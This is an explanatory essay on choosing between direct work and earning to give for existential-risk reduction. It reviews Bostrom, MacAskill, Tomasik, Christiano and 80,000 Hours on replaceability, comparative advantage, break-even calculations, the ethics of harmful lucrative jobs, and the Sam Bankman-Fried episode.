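# Choosing a career route to long-term risk work: research, journalism, politics, funding and earning to give

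## The choice and the routes open to a newcomer

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if people survived. In *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), a short guide for general readers, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, attributed most of the danger to human activity. Humanity has already survived asteroids, volcanoes and plagues for a very long time, so extinction from natural causes looks unlikely in the next couple of centuries. Bostrom expected the biggest risks to come from future technologies, among them engineered organisms, nanotechnology weapons and machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

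People who want to reduce these risks can do direct work, which means doing research, reporting, policy or organisational work themselves. Or they can earn to give, which means choosing or keeping a job for its pay and donating a substantial part of the income to people who do direct work.

The usual reason for spending a career on long-term risk is how much humanity stands to lose. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom reasons in expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, so lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred million is worth about a hundred million lives. (The FAQ gives ten billion, which is a hundred times too high, but the error doesn't affect the reasoning.) *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), his journal article of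 the same year, argues that many theories of value give even small reductions in risk an enormous expected value. But he concedes in the FAQ that moral philosophers have reached no consensus on how much future people count.

A person can reject the astronomical sums and still think the work worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They say this case does not depend on longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important moral tasks.

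80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives careers advice, estimates that "only a few thousand" people work on the dangers of advanced AI, compared with millions in conventional social causes.

The probabilities are much less certain. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk this century at 10 to 20%, and he warned that these figures rest heavily on subjective judgement. By contrast, over 30% of respondents to a public survey cited in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* guessed that the chance was below one in ten million. Specialists know more than the public, but their estimates may be too high because people who think a danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it.

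### Two early lists

Bostrom closed his FAQ with the question "How can I help?", and his answer is an early statement of the choice newcomers face. Readers could spread the main ideas, translate papers, cite the work in academic articles and policy reports, cover the topic sensibly in the media, or fund people and organisations. For most people, he wrote, the most effective way to contribute is "probably by donating money", because donating makes use of the division of labour.

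In this sentence, Bostrom doesn't estimate what a donation achieves or compare donating with a career in research or politics. The advice does fit his earlier claim in the same document that research into existential risk is a strong candidate for the most cost-effective way to reduce it. If research is the best use of money and most readers cannot do it themselves, it makes sense for them to pay someone who can. Bostrom had a stake in this advice because he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, the first recipient the document names. The same text is online as the institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

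Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, drew up a longer list for AI alone. He then ran the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sorted the options into three groups:

- Meta-work builds up resources that will be useful whatever turns out to need doing. Earning money belongs here, as do improving one's own skills and building a community.
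- Strategy work tries to find out what needs doing, through forecasts, models and analyses of possible interventions. Volunteers could take on small pieces of it, such as summarising a body of literature for the main author of a paper.
- Direct work attacks the problem itself, through technical research, political action or the promotion of safety among AI researchers.

Muehlhauser wrote much of the direct-work list as questions, such as whether governments should regulate the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) and whether researchers should try to speed it up. He cited authors on both sides and knew of no group then campaigning for regulation. Money and skills are useful under that much uncertainty because their owner can decide later where to use them. But he warned that people who do only meta-work for a while may never move on to other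 work, so he advised them to give a small sum, say $15 a month, to strategy or direct work from the start.

A student in the last year of high school replied to his post, saying they could not choose between health charities and existential risk. The student called their programming "abysmal", admitted to procrastinating, and thought a low-stress, fairly well-paid job with regular donations might suit them best. Another reader told the student to ask 80,000 Hours for a call.

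### The routes in 2026

Effective altruism is a movement that began around 2009 to 2011 and tries to find and do what helps others most. 80,000 Hours grew out of it in Oxford in 2011, when Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill were wondering what to do with their own careers. The name refers to the length of a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Much of the literature on careers in long-term risk work comes from people in the effective altruism movement, who share many of its assumptions and in some cases its funders.

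80,000 Hours is open about these ties. It considers itself part of the effective altruism and AI safety communities, and its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose research it also draws on. It has advised over 7,500 people one to one, and more than 3,000 people have told it that they changed their career plans because of it and expect to do more good as a result. What they achieved may differ from what they expected.

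80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* lists 24 entries. Several are research jobs: technical work on AI safety, research on AI policy, and "macrostrategy", the attempt to map how AI will change the world and what deserves priority. Others lead into government, through congressional staff posts, diplomacy or electoral politics. The list also includes journalism, advocacy, grantmaking (deciding which projects receive donated money) and earning to give. Some entries concern biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

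Six of the 24 carry the label "key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding (bringing more people into the work), grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance (combining technical expertise with policy). Journalism and earning to give do not have this label. 80,000 Hours also lists both under "other top paths" in its website menu, separately from its AI-focused paths.

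Thirteen years later, the option that Bostrom thought best for most people had become one entry among two dozen. The field's needs had changed, but the two lists also address different readers. Bostrom was writing about "most people", while 80,000 Hours aims its list at unusually ambitious, high-performing people. It advises them to start from a broad set of promising routes and then choose by personal fit, meaning how well they can expect to do in a role compared with others who might take it. Both pieces of advice could be right, so a newcomer has to work out which audience they belong to, which is hard to judge about oneself.

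Not every route requires a specialist degree. The review *US electoral politics* lists adaptability, hustle and skill with people as the traits that count, and says that many backgrounds can help. A newcomer to politics must put up with fairly low pay and insecure work. A love of politics may not be essential, and some wariness of it can protect against partisanship.

### Four ideas for comparing routes

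Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and gives CPR himself. The victim survives with a permanently damaged spine, but would have recovered fully if the paramedics had given the treatment. The bystander's counterfactual impact is therefore the spinal injury, even though he appears to have saved a life.

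Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done a job about as well. A surgeon performs a hundred life-saving operations, but if she had gone into another profession, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have saved many of the same patients. 80,000 Hours relied on this idea in its early years, but in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) it apologised for having sometimes oversimplified it, and worried that it had discouraged people from taking useful jobs. The surgeon example shows that her impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. The hospital might have failed to fill the post or hired someone much worse, and whoever would have taken the job is now free to do something else of value.

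How much worse the runner-up is than the best applicant depends on how unequal the applicants are. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated this in a spreadsheet with randomly drawn applicants. When ability followed a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap between the top two shrank as more people applied and settled at about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap grew with the number of applicants when ability followed a log-normal curve, as incomes roughly do, with a few people far ahead of the rest. In that case, having more applicants makes the winner harder to replace, though most applicants assume the opposite.

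According to the article, the model cannot settle which curve describes real jobs in this field, and real gaps between applicants may be smaller because people who would be very bad at a job or are overqualified for it rarely apply. The gaps also shrink when an employer hires several people at once. In the log-normal version, the tenth and eleventh applicants differ by only a twentieth as much as the top two.

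Bostrom based his advice on the division of labour, in which people specialise and rely on others for everything else. Householders, for example, pay taxes for a fire brigade instead of each training to put out fires. Comparative advantage helps determine who should specialise in what. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still leave him the typing, because doing it herself would take time from her legal work.

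80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* uses a small model to apply comparative advantage to donors and direct workers. In the model, a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, and each direct worker costs $2 to employ.

| | Value produced in direct work | Money donated when earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| Each Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Each Dave | 1 | $2 |

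If all the Daves earn, they raise $60, enough to employ all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units of value. If 20 Carlies earn instead, they raise $80, enough to employ the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, who together produce only 60 units. The Daves should earn, even though each of them earns less than a Carlie would, because the community gives up half a unit of direct work for each dollar a Dave earns, compared with three quarters of a unit for each dollar a Carlie earns.

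How many people should donate rather than do direct work depends on how much each can give. If each Dave could donate $4, 20 Daves would raise enough to employ everyone else, so the remaining ten could join the direct work. Bostrom's claim that most people should donate therefore depends on pay, costs and abilities in the actual field, and can't be established from the division of labour alone.

Comparative advantage can also conflict with personal fit. Suppose a group needs exactly one researcher and one outreach worker. Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. The best arrangement puts Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, for a total of 8 rather than 6 the other way round. Yet Dave is half as good as Carlie at research and more than half as good at outreach, so fit alone would put him in outreach. The best arrangement also depends on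 Dave agreeing to do research. If he insists on outreach, Carlie should do the research, because a second outreach worker would add nothing.

Real cases are rarely this tidy, but 80,000 Hours had one in its early days, when both Todd and a colleague named Matt could have run the organisation or earned money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, and divided the roles accordingly. Todd's *How can we best work together as a community* presents earning to give as a form of coordination between people who share a goal. Someone without such a colleague for comparison can ask an employer how large a yearly donation it would accept in place of their work. The answer is rough, and the employer may want both the work and the donation.

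### Kinds of evidence

No existential catastrophe has ever occurred, so nobody can rank the routes by the catastrophes they prevented. The available evidence is less direct.

| Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Its conclusions depend on disputed values and on facts that argument alone cannot supply |
| Biography | Successful people leave records; those who failed on the same route mostly do not |
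| Surveys | Volunteers answer them, often from inside the movement, and describe themselves |
| Programme and hiring records | They show whom selectors chose, and rarely how the rejected would have done |
| Psychological research on selection | It comes mostly from ordinary jobs, where good performance is easier to recognise |
| Field experiments | They measure near-term effects, such as a change of opinion, rather than a change in risk |
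| Election results | Races are few, and many causes lie behind each result |
| Records of giving | They trace where money went more reliably than what it achieved |

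## The argument for earning money and donating it

The philosopher Peter Unger recommended taking a lucrative job in order to give to charity before the idea had a name. In a passage from *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012), he describes a professor of corporate law who enjoys her university post. At a top firm she could earn far more, give most of it to save children in distant countries, and still be modestly well off. Unger concludes that many academic lawyers do something seriously wrong by staying in their university posts. He gave similar advice to philosophers early in their careers, but allowed that an older one might be unable to earn much more in another job.

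Unger argued from duty. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, added replaceability to the case in *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (2006). If a jobseeker turns down a sought-after post at an advocacy group and joins a corporation instead, the group still fills the post, and her donations let it hire more people. Tomasik last updated the essay substantially in 2019. He took the essay's idea partly from Jack Norris, a founder of Vegan Outreach, who wrote in 2004 that vegans with money could pay for the movement's educational materials. Tomasik also suggested the phrase "earning to give" for what 80,000 Hours had been calling "professional philanthropy".

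Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, reached a similar conclusion from comparative advantage. His essay *Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009) describes a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen. The lawyer could instead have worked an extra hour at the office and used the pay to hire someone for five hours at the kitchen. Yudkowsky makes an exception for lawyers who do a solid block of legal work that the kitchen needs, and he doesn't mind if they serve soup to stay motivated, as long as they also donate some money. The example suits his argument because serving soup uses none of the lawyer's training, but much direct work on long-term risk needs scarce skills, which the would-be donor may have.

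### Sophie's two job offers

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, systematically defends earning to give. He asks which altruistic careers do the most good, leaving aside what anyone is obliged to do. People commonly rank charity work first because it "makes a difference". MacAskill accepts that standard but argues that charity work is usually not the best option by it.

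His conclusion, which he calls the Weak Claim, is that it is typically better to give from a higher-paid but "morally innocuous" career than to work in the charity sector. A career is innocuous in his sense if there is no strong moral objection to it apart from its consequences. (He also defends a Strong Claim, about morally controversial jobs.)

MacAskill's example is Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world and earn an average of $50,000 a year over her career, or she could take a job that pays an average of $150,000 a year and donate two thirds of it. Either way, she has $50,000 a year to live on. He gives four reasons for her to take the second job.

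The first is the financial discrepancy. Sophie's $100,000 a year pays for two charity workers at the salary she would have earned as one, so charities gain one more worker than if she had taken the job herself.

Money can also be spent on almost anything, so a donor can support the best cause she knows of, while a jobseeker has to choose among organisations that will hire her. MacAskill cites an estimate by the Disease Control Priorities Project that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good as the median programme with the same resources. By that estimate, donating half a charity worker's salary to one of the best programmes would do 30 times as much good as spending the full salary on the median one.

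Over a 30-year career, new evidence and new ethical arguments will probably change Sophie's mind about which cause matters most. If she is a donor, she can send her next donation to a different cause, whereas a specialist in poverty relief would find it much harder to move into green technology.

The last argument is replaceability. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and the next applicant would save nine, so she would save one extra life a week by taking the job. If she turned down the lucrative job, somebody else would take that too, but that person would probably donate very little, so nearly all of her giving is additional.

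MacAskill multiplies these considerations together. He guesses that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, that they could work for a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity job would have happened without her. Halving the value of the charity job doubles the relative value of giving, so he estimates that she would make 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much difference by donating. He calls these figures conservative.

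### Testing the factor of 40

The first factor depends on a large gap in pay. MacAskill gives starting salaries of about $32,000 for a charity officer and $50,000 before bonuses in some areas of finance. At senior levels the charity officer reaches about $100,000, while the financier may earn hundreds of thousands or even millions. A few very high incomes pull up the average in finance, and MacAskill concedes that the gap between median earners might be less than threefold. Tomasik adds that the cost of employing a charity worker includes payroll taxes, office space and administration as well as salary.

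Some people who set out to earn and give will never donate as much as they planned. MacAskill considers three possible reasons: they may burn out, fail to get a lucrative job, or adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests that donors join a community of like-minded people, try to become doctors or pilots if they can't get into finance, and announce their intentions publicly or even sign a binding deed. He doesn't think these risks affect the core of his argument, but the calculation should include them. If they halve the average donation, the figure of 40 falls to 20.

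The factor of ten raises the total more than the other two factors, and it has little to do with earning as such. It applies only if Sophie would work for an ordinary charity but donate to an excellent one. If the excellent charity offers her a job, this factor drops to one and the total falls from 40 to 4. Newcomers to long-term risk work are often in that position, since the organisation they would like to join may be the one they would fund.

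A tenfold advantage is also harder to find in this field than in global health, where researchers can count the illnesses a programme prevents. When estimates are poor, the project that looks best is often one whose estimate happens to be too high, so donors should expect its real advantage to be smaller than it appears.

Tomasik sees another reason for some people to work in a cause themselves. Private-sector pay may be 3, 5 or 15 times nonprofit pay, but he thinks the cost-effectiveness of donations can vary by a factor of 20, 50 or 100. Someone who learns through their work where money does the most good may therefore contribute more than another donor would. Tomasik adds that donors can get much of this knowledge by befriending or hiring experts.

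The advantage of flexibility is also limited. In rough draft notes on career choice, Paul Christiano (2013), who later became a leading AI safety researcher, agreed that donors can easily redirect their money, but argued that people learn which projects matter because somebody does the work, not just because time passes. If ignorance is the main problem, a person could do direct work that reduces it, and keeping money for later has no clear advantage over that. Christiano granted that a banker's skills remain useful when a project ends, while some of the project worker's do not.

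### Who does the job otherwise

MacAskill supposes that half of the benefit would have happened anyway, which gives a replaceability factor of 2. His example of the two doctors is much less favourable to direct work. If the next applicant would save nine lives out of ten, the factor is 10 and the total becomes 200. But the example covers only the next applicant, and MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex.

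Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), examines a complication he calls the Iteration Effect. The person who would have taken Sophie's job takes another one instead, which displaces someone else, who then displaces another person. A proper analysis has to add up the gains and losses at every step in the chain. Todd still thought this worth doing, because he held that the job-related consequences of a career choice typically determine which choice is ethically better.

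A good applicant can add much more value than a comparison with the runner-up suggests, because the runner-up can take another job and displace someone else in turn. Tomasik imagines nonprofits that have fixed budgets and all rank applicants in the same order. Suppose there are five posts, and the five best applicants would produce 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 units of value, for a total of 40. A newcomer who would produce 9.5 units joins the pool. She may beat the runner-up for her job by only half a unit, but the runner-up finds a post elsewhere, and the person left without a post is the one who would have produced 6. The total rises to 43.5, so she adds 3.5 units. Tomasik expects the real gain to be somewhat smaller, because the weakest worker won't always be the one to leave and a talented newcomer may cost more.

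A similar correction applies to donations, which MacAskill treats as buying entirely new work. In another of Tomasik's examples, a donor pays $40,000 for an organisation to hire an analyst named Bob, who produces 1.3 units of work. Without the donation, Bob would have produced 1 unit at a different charity. That charity now hires Chris, who produces 0.6 units and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. The donation therefore adds 1.3 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.9 units. A hire can also cost the movement more than the salary. If a gifted organiser draws a $25,000 salary but would have donated $75,000 a year from a corporate job, their work costs the movement $100,000.

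Economists have a standard way to estimate how many jobs one extra jobseeker brings about, and 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies it to careers. An additional jobseeker pushes wages down very slightly. Employers respond by creating jobs, and some other workers respond by leaving for different industries. The expected number of extra jobs is

demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

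where the elasticities measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in pay. If both respond equally, one entrant adds half a job. If employers respond twice as strongly as workers, the entrant adds two thirds of a job.

| Kind of job | Extra jobs per entrant | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training and licensed professions | Close to 0 | Regulation limits the number of places |
| Banking and consultancy | Under 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
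| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers care about the sector and stay when pay falls |
| Very specialised posts | Close to 1 | Employers struggle to find anyone suitable |

These are educated guesses, since economists have few measurements for particular industries, and they cover only the number of jobs, not how well people do them. Still, if charity workers were all equally good, the range of 0.5 to 1 would put MacAskill's replaceability factor between 2 and 1. For very specialised work, such as a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell, the factor would be close to 1 and so make almost no difference.

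Ben Kuhn's essay *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives one reason why employers may not have a replacement ready: some firms hire everyone who is good enough. According to Kuhn, the trading firm Jane Street does this, so a person who turns it down leaves it with one fewer employee. A commenter named Paul replied that the firm's standard for "good enough" must depend on how crowded the industry is. If more people enter finance, the standard should slowly rise and offset part of each newcomer's effect. Todd estimated in another comment that one entrant adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs in an ordinary market.

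The replaced share is real, varies a lot between jobs, and is probably smallest in the specialised work that matters most here. By March 2014, Tomasik was no longer sure that jobs were as replaceable as he had suggested, he wrote in a comment appended to *Making Money Making Change* (2014). He still thought that people considering low-level nonprofit posts should probably earn to give instead if they could make large sums in a harmless industry.

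### Why high earners are expensive to replace

The labour market is a more serious problem for the donor than replaceability. Talented people in finance or technology might hope to earn $20 million over a career, which looks like enough to employ several good researchers for life. But Christiano asks why equally competent people would become researchers for several times less money. If they could earn as much as the donor, the donor's salary would hire few of them. People who can earn a great deal usually have skills that direct work also needs, such as judgement, technical ability or a talent for management, and the researchers a donor can afford may lack them.

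Christiano therefore replaces the question "how replaceable am I?" with one about comparative advantage. In an example with invented figures, a banker could either produce 3 units of value a year in a research organisation or earn $300,000 a year beyond what she spends on herself. Her donations could hire three people who would each leave an unrelated job for $100,000 a year and produce 0.8 units in research. Together they would produce 2.4 units, so she should do the research herself. In general, she should earn to give only if the people she can hire produce more value per dollar of their pay than she would produce per dollar of the earnings she gives up.

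The answer changes if Alice likes research enough to do it for $60,000. The banker can then hire five people like her, who produce 4 units. This is plausible, since Christiano had seen many people turn down salaries at least twice as high to do work they enjoyed. But a donor can't create such enthusiasm with money alone. The job itself has to be attractive, and people who take it without caring about the goal tend to work less flexibly and creatively when nobody is checking. Christiano thinks the resulting loss is quite large in practice.

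He describes several kinds of people who should still earn money to donate. Some have skills that are no use to the cause. Others get as much satisfaction from giving as from doing the work, while their replacements would love the job. Some are unusually willing to work 80-hour weeks in an industry that pays well for long hours. Earning can also make sense where other people will accept lower pay to work for a cause but would never donate to it.

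The value of donating depends largely on the marginal hire, the person an organisation would take on if it had a little more money. If that person is keen and able, the organisation is short of funding and donations help a lot. If the best available person is a poor substitute or wants a very high salary, the organisation is short of talent. A field may also have more capable enthusiasts than it can pay, so some of them have to provide the money. If such a field needed two direct workers for every donor, Christiano thinks the one third of people with the greatest comparative advantage in earning should be the donors.

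In an appendix, Christiano applied this to a banker considering a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement. The banker should estimate how well they would do the charity's work, find out what people who would do it equally well typically earn elsewhere, and compare that with what they could earn in banking. If banking pays them much more than it would pay those people, they should probably stay. Overall, Christiano favoured direct work, except for people particularly suited to a lucrative career. He reasoned from a model and offered no data. On that model, the objection is serious for a programmer who could do technical AI research, but mostly irrelevant to an airline pilot whose skills have no use in the field.

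By 2015, 80,000 Hours had come to regard replaceability as a "relatively weak argument" for earning to give. It still held that people who donate 30% or more of their income give money that charities would very probably never have received otherwise. But it put more weight on four other reasons:

- Some people have an unusually strong comparative advantage in earning.
- Donors can move their money to whichever cause is most pressing at the time.
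- Good research exists on which uses of money are most effective.
- High-earning jobs often build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that are useful later.

The first of these is consistent with Christiano's test, and the second combines two of MacAskill's arguments. The third is considerably weaker for existential risk than for global health, because existential risk work lacks measurable results. Career capital can favour either route. Tomasik observes that nonprofits gladly hire former McKinsey consultants, while McKinsey may be wary of a former animal activist. Christiano thought that the skills and contacts gained in a particular kind of direct work are most useful for doing more of that work.

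### A break-even rule

A person can compare the two routes with a short calculation. If they would donate D a year and a post costs S a year, including overheads, their donation funds D/S of a post. Let M be the yearly value of the marginal post, which is the good that results when an organisation can afford one more hire, minus the good that hire would have done elsewhere. Earning to give then produces (D/S) × M a year.

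For direct work, let p be the chance of getting the job. Let m be the applicant's margin, the value of their work minus the value of the next candidate's. (If that candidate would find another job in the field, the right comparison is with whoever drops out at the end of the chain.) Direct work produces p × m a year on average, so it wins when

p × m > (D/S) × M

MacAskill's case fits this rule. Sophie already has the charity's offer, so p is 1. If her charity post is worth 1 unit, then her margin is 0.5, the marginal post at the better charity is worth 10, and D/S is 2. Earning gives 20 units (10 × 2) and direct work gives 0.5, so earning gives 40 times as much.

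An ordinary earner interested in long-term risk might earn $80,000 and donate 10% of it, or $8,000. If a post costs $160,000, that donation funds 0.05 of a post, so it takes 20 such donors to employ one person. These figures are illustrative assumptions. If this earner has a job offer and, like Sophie, a margin of half a post, and would fund the same kind of post as the one they might fill, direct work is worth ten times as much as giving (0.5 against 0.05).

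The answers differ because Sophie's donation funds 40 times as much of a post as the ordinary earner's does, and because she gives to a charity ten times as effective as the one she would have joined. Replaceability is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

On the same assumptions, a donor who gives $100,000 a year funds 0.625 of a post. The table shows the margin each person needs for direct work to break even, as a percentage of the marginal post's value.

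| Chance of getting the job | Donor of $8,000 | Donor of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 125% |
| 20% | 25% | 312.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 625% |
| 5% | 100% | 1,250% |

At a 10% chance, someone who would otherwise donate $8,000 must be better than the next candidate by half the value of a marginal post for direct work to match donating. If ability follows a bell curve, as in one version of 80,000 Hours' hiring simulation, the best applicant leads by only about 0.3 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is worth a fifth of a marginal post, which is also an assumption, that lead is worth only 6% of a post, and donating is much better. If a few applicants are far ahead of the rest, the best of them might have a lead worth a whole post, which would make direct work twice as valuable as donating.

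For an ordinary earner, then, the result depends on the margin. They know roughly what they can donate, and an employer can tell them what a post costs, but their margin could be worth anywhere from nothing to more than a whole post, and can even be negative if the employer picks the wrong person. The donor of $100,000 needs a larger margin and, even with a firm offer, should take the job only if that margin is worth more than five eighths of a marginal post.

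The margin also depends on M. If the ordinary earner can find posts to fund that are ten times as valuable as the one they might fill, the margin they need with a firm offer rises from 5% to 50% of the value of a post like their own. M tends to fall as a field's total funding grows, because donors usually fund the best posts first.

The chance of getting the job matters less than the table suggests if the applicant can keep working and donating until an offer arrives. Applying is then worth p × m + (1 − p) × (D/S) × M, since an unsuccessful applicant still gives as before. Compare this with donating for certain and p cancels out, which leaves

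m > (D/S) × M

The ordinary earner now needs a margin of only 5%, whatever the odds, so even the 6% from the bell-curve example is just enough. The odds matter again when the attempt itself is expensive, as when someone has to give up several years' salary to study before they can apply.

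## Moral limits on how the money is earned

The calculations so far assume that the well-paid job harms nobody, an assumption MacAskill drops in the second half of his paper. His Strong Claim is that donating from a higher-paid but morally controversial career is often ethically better than donating from a lower-paid innocuous one. He calls a career controversial if there is typically a strong moral reason against it that doesn't depend on its overall consequences. His examples are petrochemicals, the arms industry and speculation on wheat, which can make food prices less stable for the world's poor. Such jobs can pay more because fewer people want them.

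He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as those of a hit man or a child trafficker, because the moral reasons against them are much stronger, a decent person could hardly bear the work, and a donor who did such work would put other people off donating.

### When harm at work might be permissible

Harming some people at work to fund donations that help more people seems similar to a surgeon killing one person and using the organs to save five patients, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. MacAskill thinks the comparison fails if the job meets either of two conditions.

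One argument for taking a harmful job is that nobody ends up worse off than if the next applicant had taken it. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, whose emissions slightly harm everyone in the world. If she refused, someone else would do the job and emit about as much carbon dioxide. Sophie might even emit less, because she cares about the harm. So nobody loses when she takes the job, and the people she helps with her donations gain. MacAskill compares her to Jim, in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who can save 19 people by killing one person who would have died anyway. Williams was a critic of utilitarianism, but he thought Jim should probably kill that person.

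The wheat speculator is harder to defend. She makes different trades than her replacement would have made, so she harms some people who would otherwise have been fine. But she meets MacAskill's other condition, because she foresees the harm without intending it and does much more good than harm. He compares this to bombing an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. Doing slightly more good than harm isn't enough, since it would be wrong to kill 100 civilians in this way to save 101. If she avoids the most damaging trades and does less harm than her replacement, he thinks she has a reason to take the job even if it pays no better than a harmless one.

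His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Few employees have that much control. A trader who worked badly on purpose would soon lose the job and the income to donate.

### Integrity and character

In another of Williams's thought experiments, a factory that makes chemical weapons offers George a job. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, someone more zealous will take the job and do far more to advance their production. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would betray his deepest commitments.

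MacAskill grants this but thinks many donors are not in George's position. Young people in particular often have no deep commitment against working in finance or oil. Others have one, but it may be based on a mistake. A climate campaigner, for example, dislikes petrochemical companies because their staff usually harm the climate. If she could do more for the climate by working for one and donating her pay, the job would serve her deeper commitment. Friedrich Engels hated working for his family's capitalist firm, but he did it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks this took more integrity than refusing would have.

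The reply about mistaken commitments works only if the campaigner's job does more good than harm. If she is wrong to think it does, her dislike of the company was justified.

The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks argued in 2013 that someone who goes into finance mainly to fund charities may turn themselves into a means rather than an end, and that work done only for the money may change what they care about. Engels is a partial counterexample, since he took the job for a purpose he fully endorsed. But whether work changes people's values is an empirical question that one example can't settle.

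MacAskill suggests trying a lucrative career for a year or two to find out how large the risks of corruption, burnout and failure are, since it would be fairly easy to move to a charity afterwards. A trial should reveal burnout or failure, but it is less likely to reveal corruption, because people whose values have shifted may no longer see the shift as a loss.

### Harm that many people share

A donor can estimate how many lives a donation saves, but it is much harder to trace the harm one banker does as part of a whole industry. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog post *If you want to do the most good*, a banker may therefore feel wholly responsible for the good and only slightly responsible for the harm. The post cites Brooke Allen, who worked on Wall Street for over three decades. Allen asked how much everyone in mortgage securitisation (packaging home loans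 into investments) would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and the answer was "More than they have ever made."

The post also argues that replaceability by itself sets no moral limit, since a drug dealer can also claim that someone else would do the job. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, even built houses, schools and health centres. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a limit in the comments. He wrote that hit men violate people's rights, whereas bankers who obey the law may at most cause harm indirectly, through the system as a whole.

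The post's author replied with an example of ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill. Together the doses are fatal, and all ten have acted wrongly. This shows that causing a harm jointly doesn't excuse it. But the hit men intend the death, while a wheat trader doesn't intend anyone to go hungry, so Chappell's distinction still has some force. Other readers doubted that food speculation causes hunger at all.

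### A stricter rule

MacAskill later co-wrote 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (first published in 2017), which is much stricter than the Strong Claim. It calls seriously harmful careers a mistake "in the vast majority of cases", even if their overall benefits seem greater than the harms. A harmful job may violate people's rights, and it can damage a donor's character and the reputation of their movement. People also tend to overestimate the benefits. Harmless alternatives often pay nearly as well, such as venture capital for someone considering a harmful part of finance.

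Moral uncertainty is another reason for caution. The article cites a survey of professional philosophers in which only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter morally. Even a convinced consequentialist should allow for the chance of being wrong.

The article allows exceptions when the benefits are about 100 times the harms and the donor is highly confident of this. People with more consequentialist views might accept a ratio of 10, and others might require over 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, a ratio of 2 to 5 may be enough. Below the threshold, a donor should also ask whether the people who lose out have consented and whether the arrangement exploits anyone.

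80,000 Hours applies this to someone who earns $200,000 in finance and donates $50,000 to a malaria charity. It values a dollar given to that charity at 80 times a dollar given to a random American, so the donation is worth $4 million on that scale. One rough estimate puts the harm done by a finance worker at about $70,000 a year, and another puts the damage from jobs that make a financial crisis more likely at $42,000. The benefits are therefore more than 50 times the harms. The results of long-term risk work are so hard to measure that someone who donates to it can seldom be highly confident of any ratio.

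### The case of Sam Bankman-Fried

In the podcast interview *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, MacAskill recalls meeting Bankman-Fried in 2012, when MacAskill was giving talks at colleges about doing good through a career. Bankman-Fried went into trading and founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He said he would give his fortune away, and FTX's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, made grants for long-term risk work. One commenter says the effective altruism movement accepted nine figures in donations from FTX. 80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried on its website as a positive example of earning to give.

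80,000 Hours (2022) also interviewed him on its podcast that February. In the episode's description, it praised his appetite for risk and argued that a donor choosing between giving away $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of giving away $15 billion should take the gamble, because its expected value is $1.5 billion. A donor who staked everything on such odds twice would have a 99% chance of ending up with nothing. The example also assumes that the money belongs to the donor.

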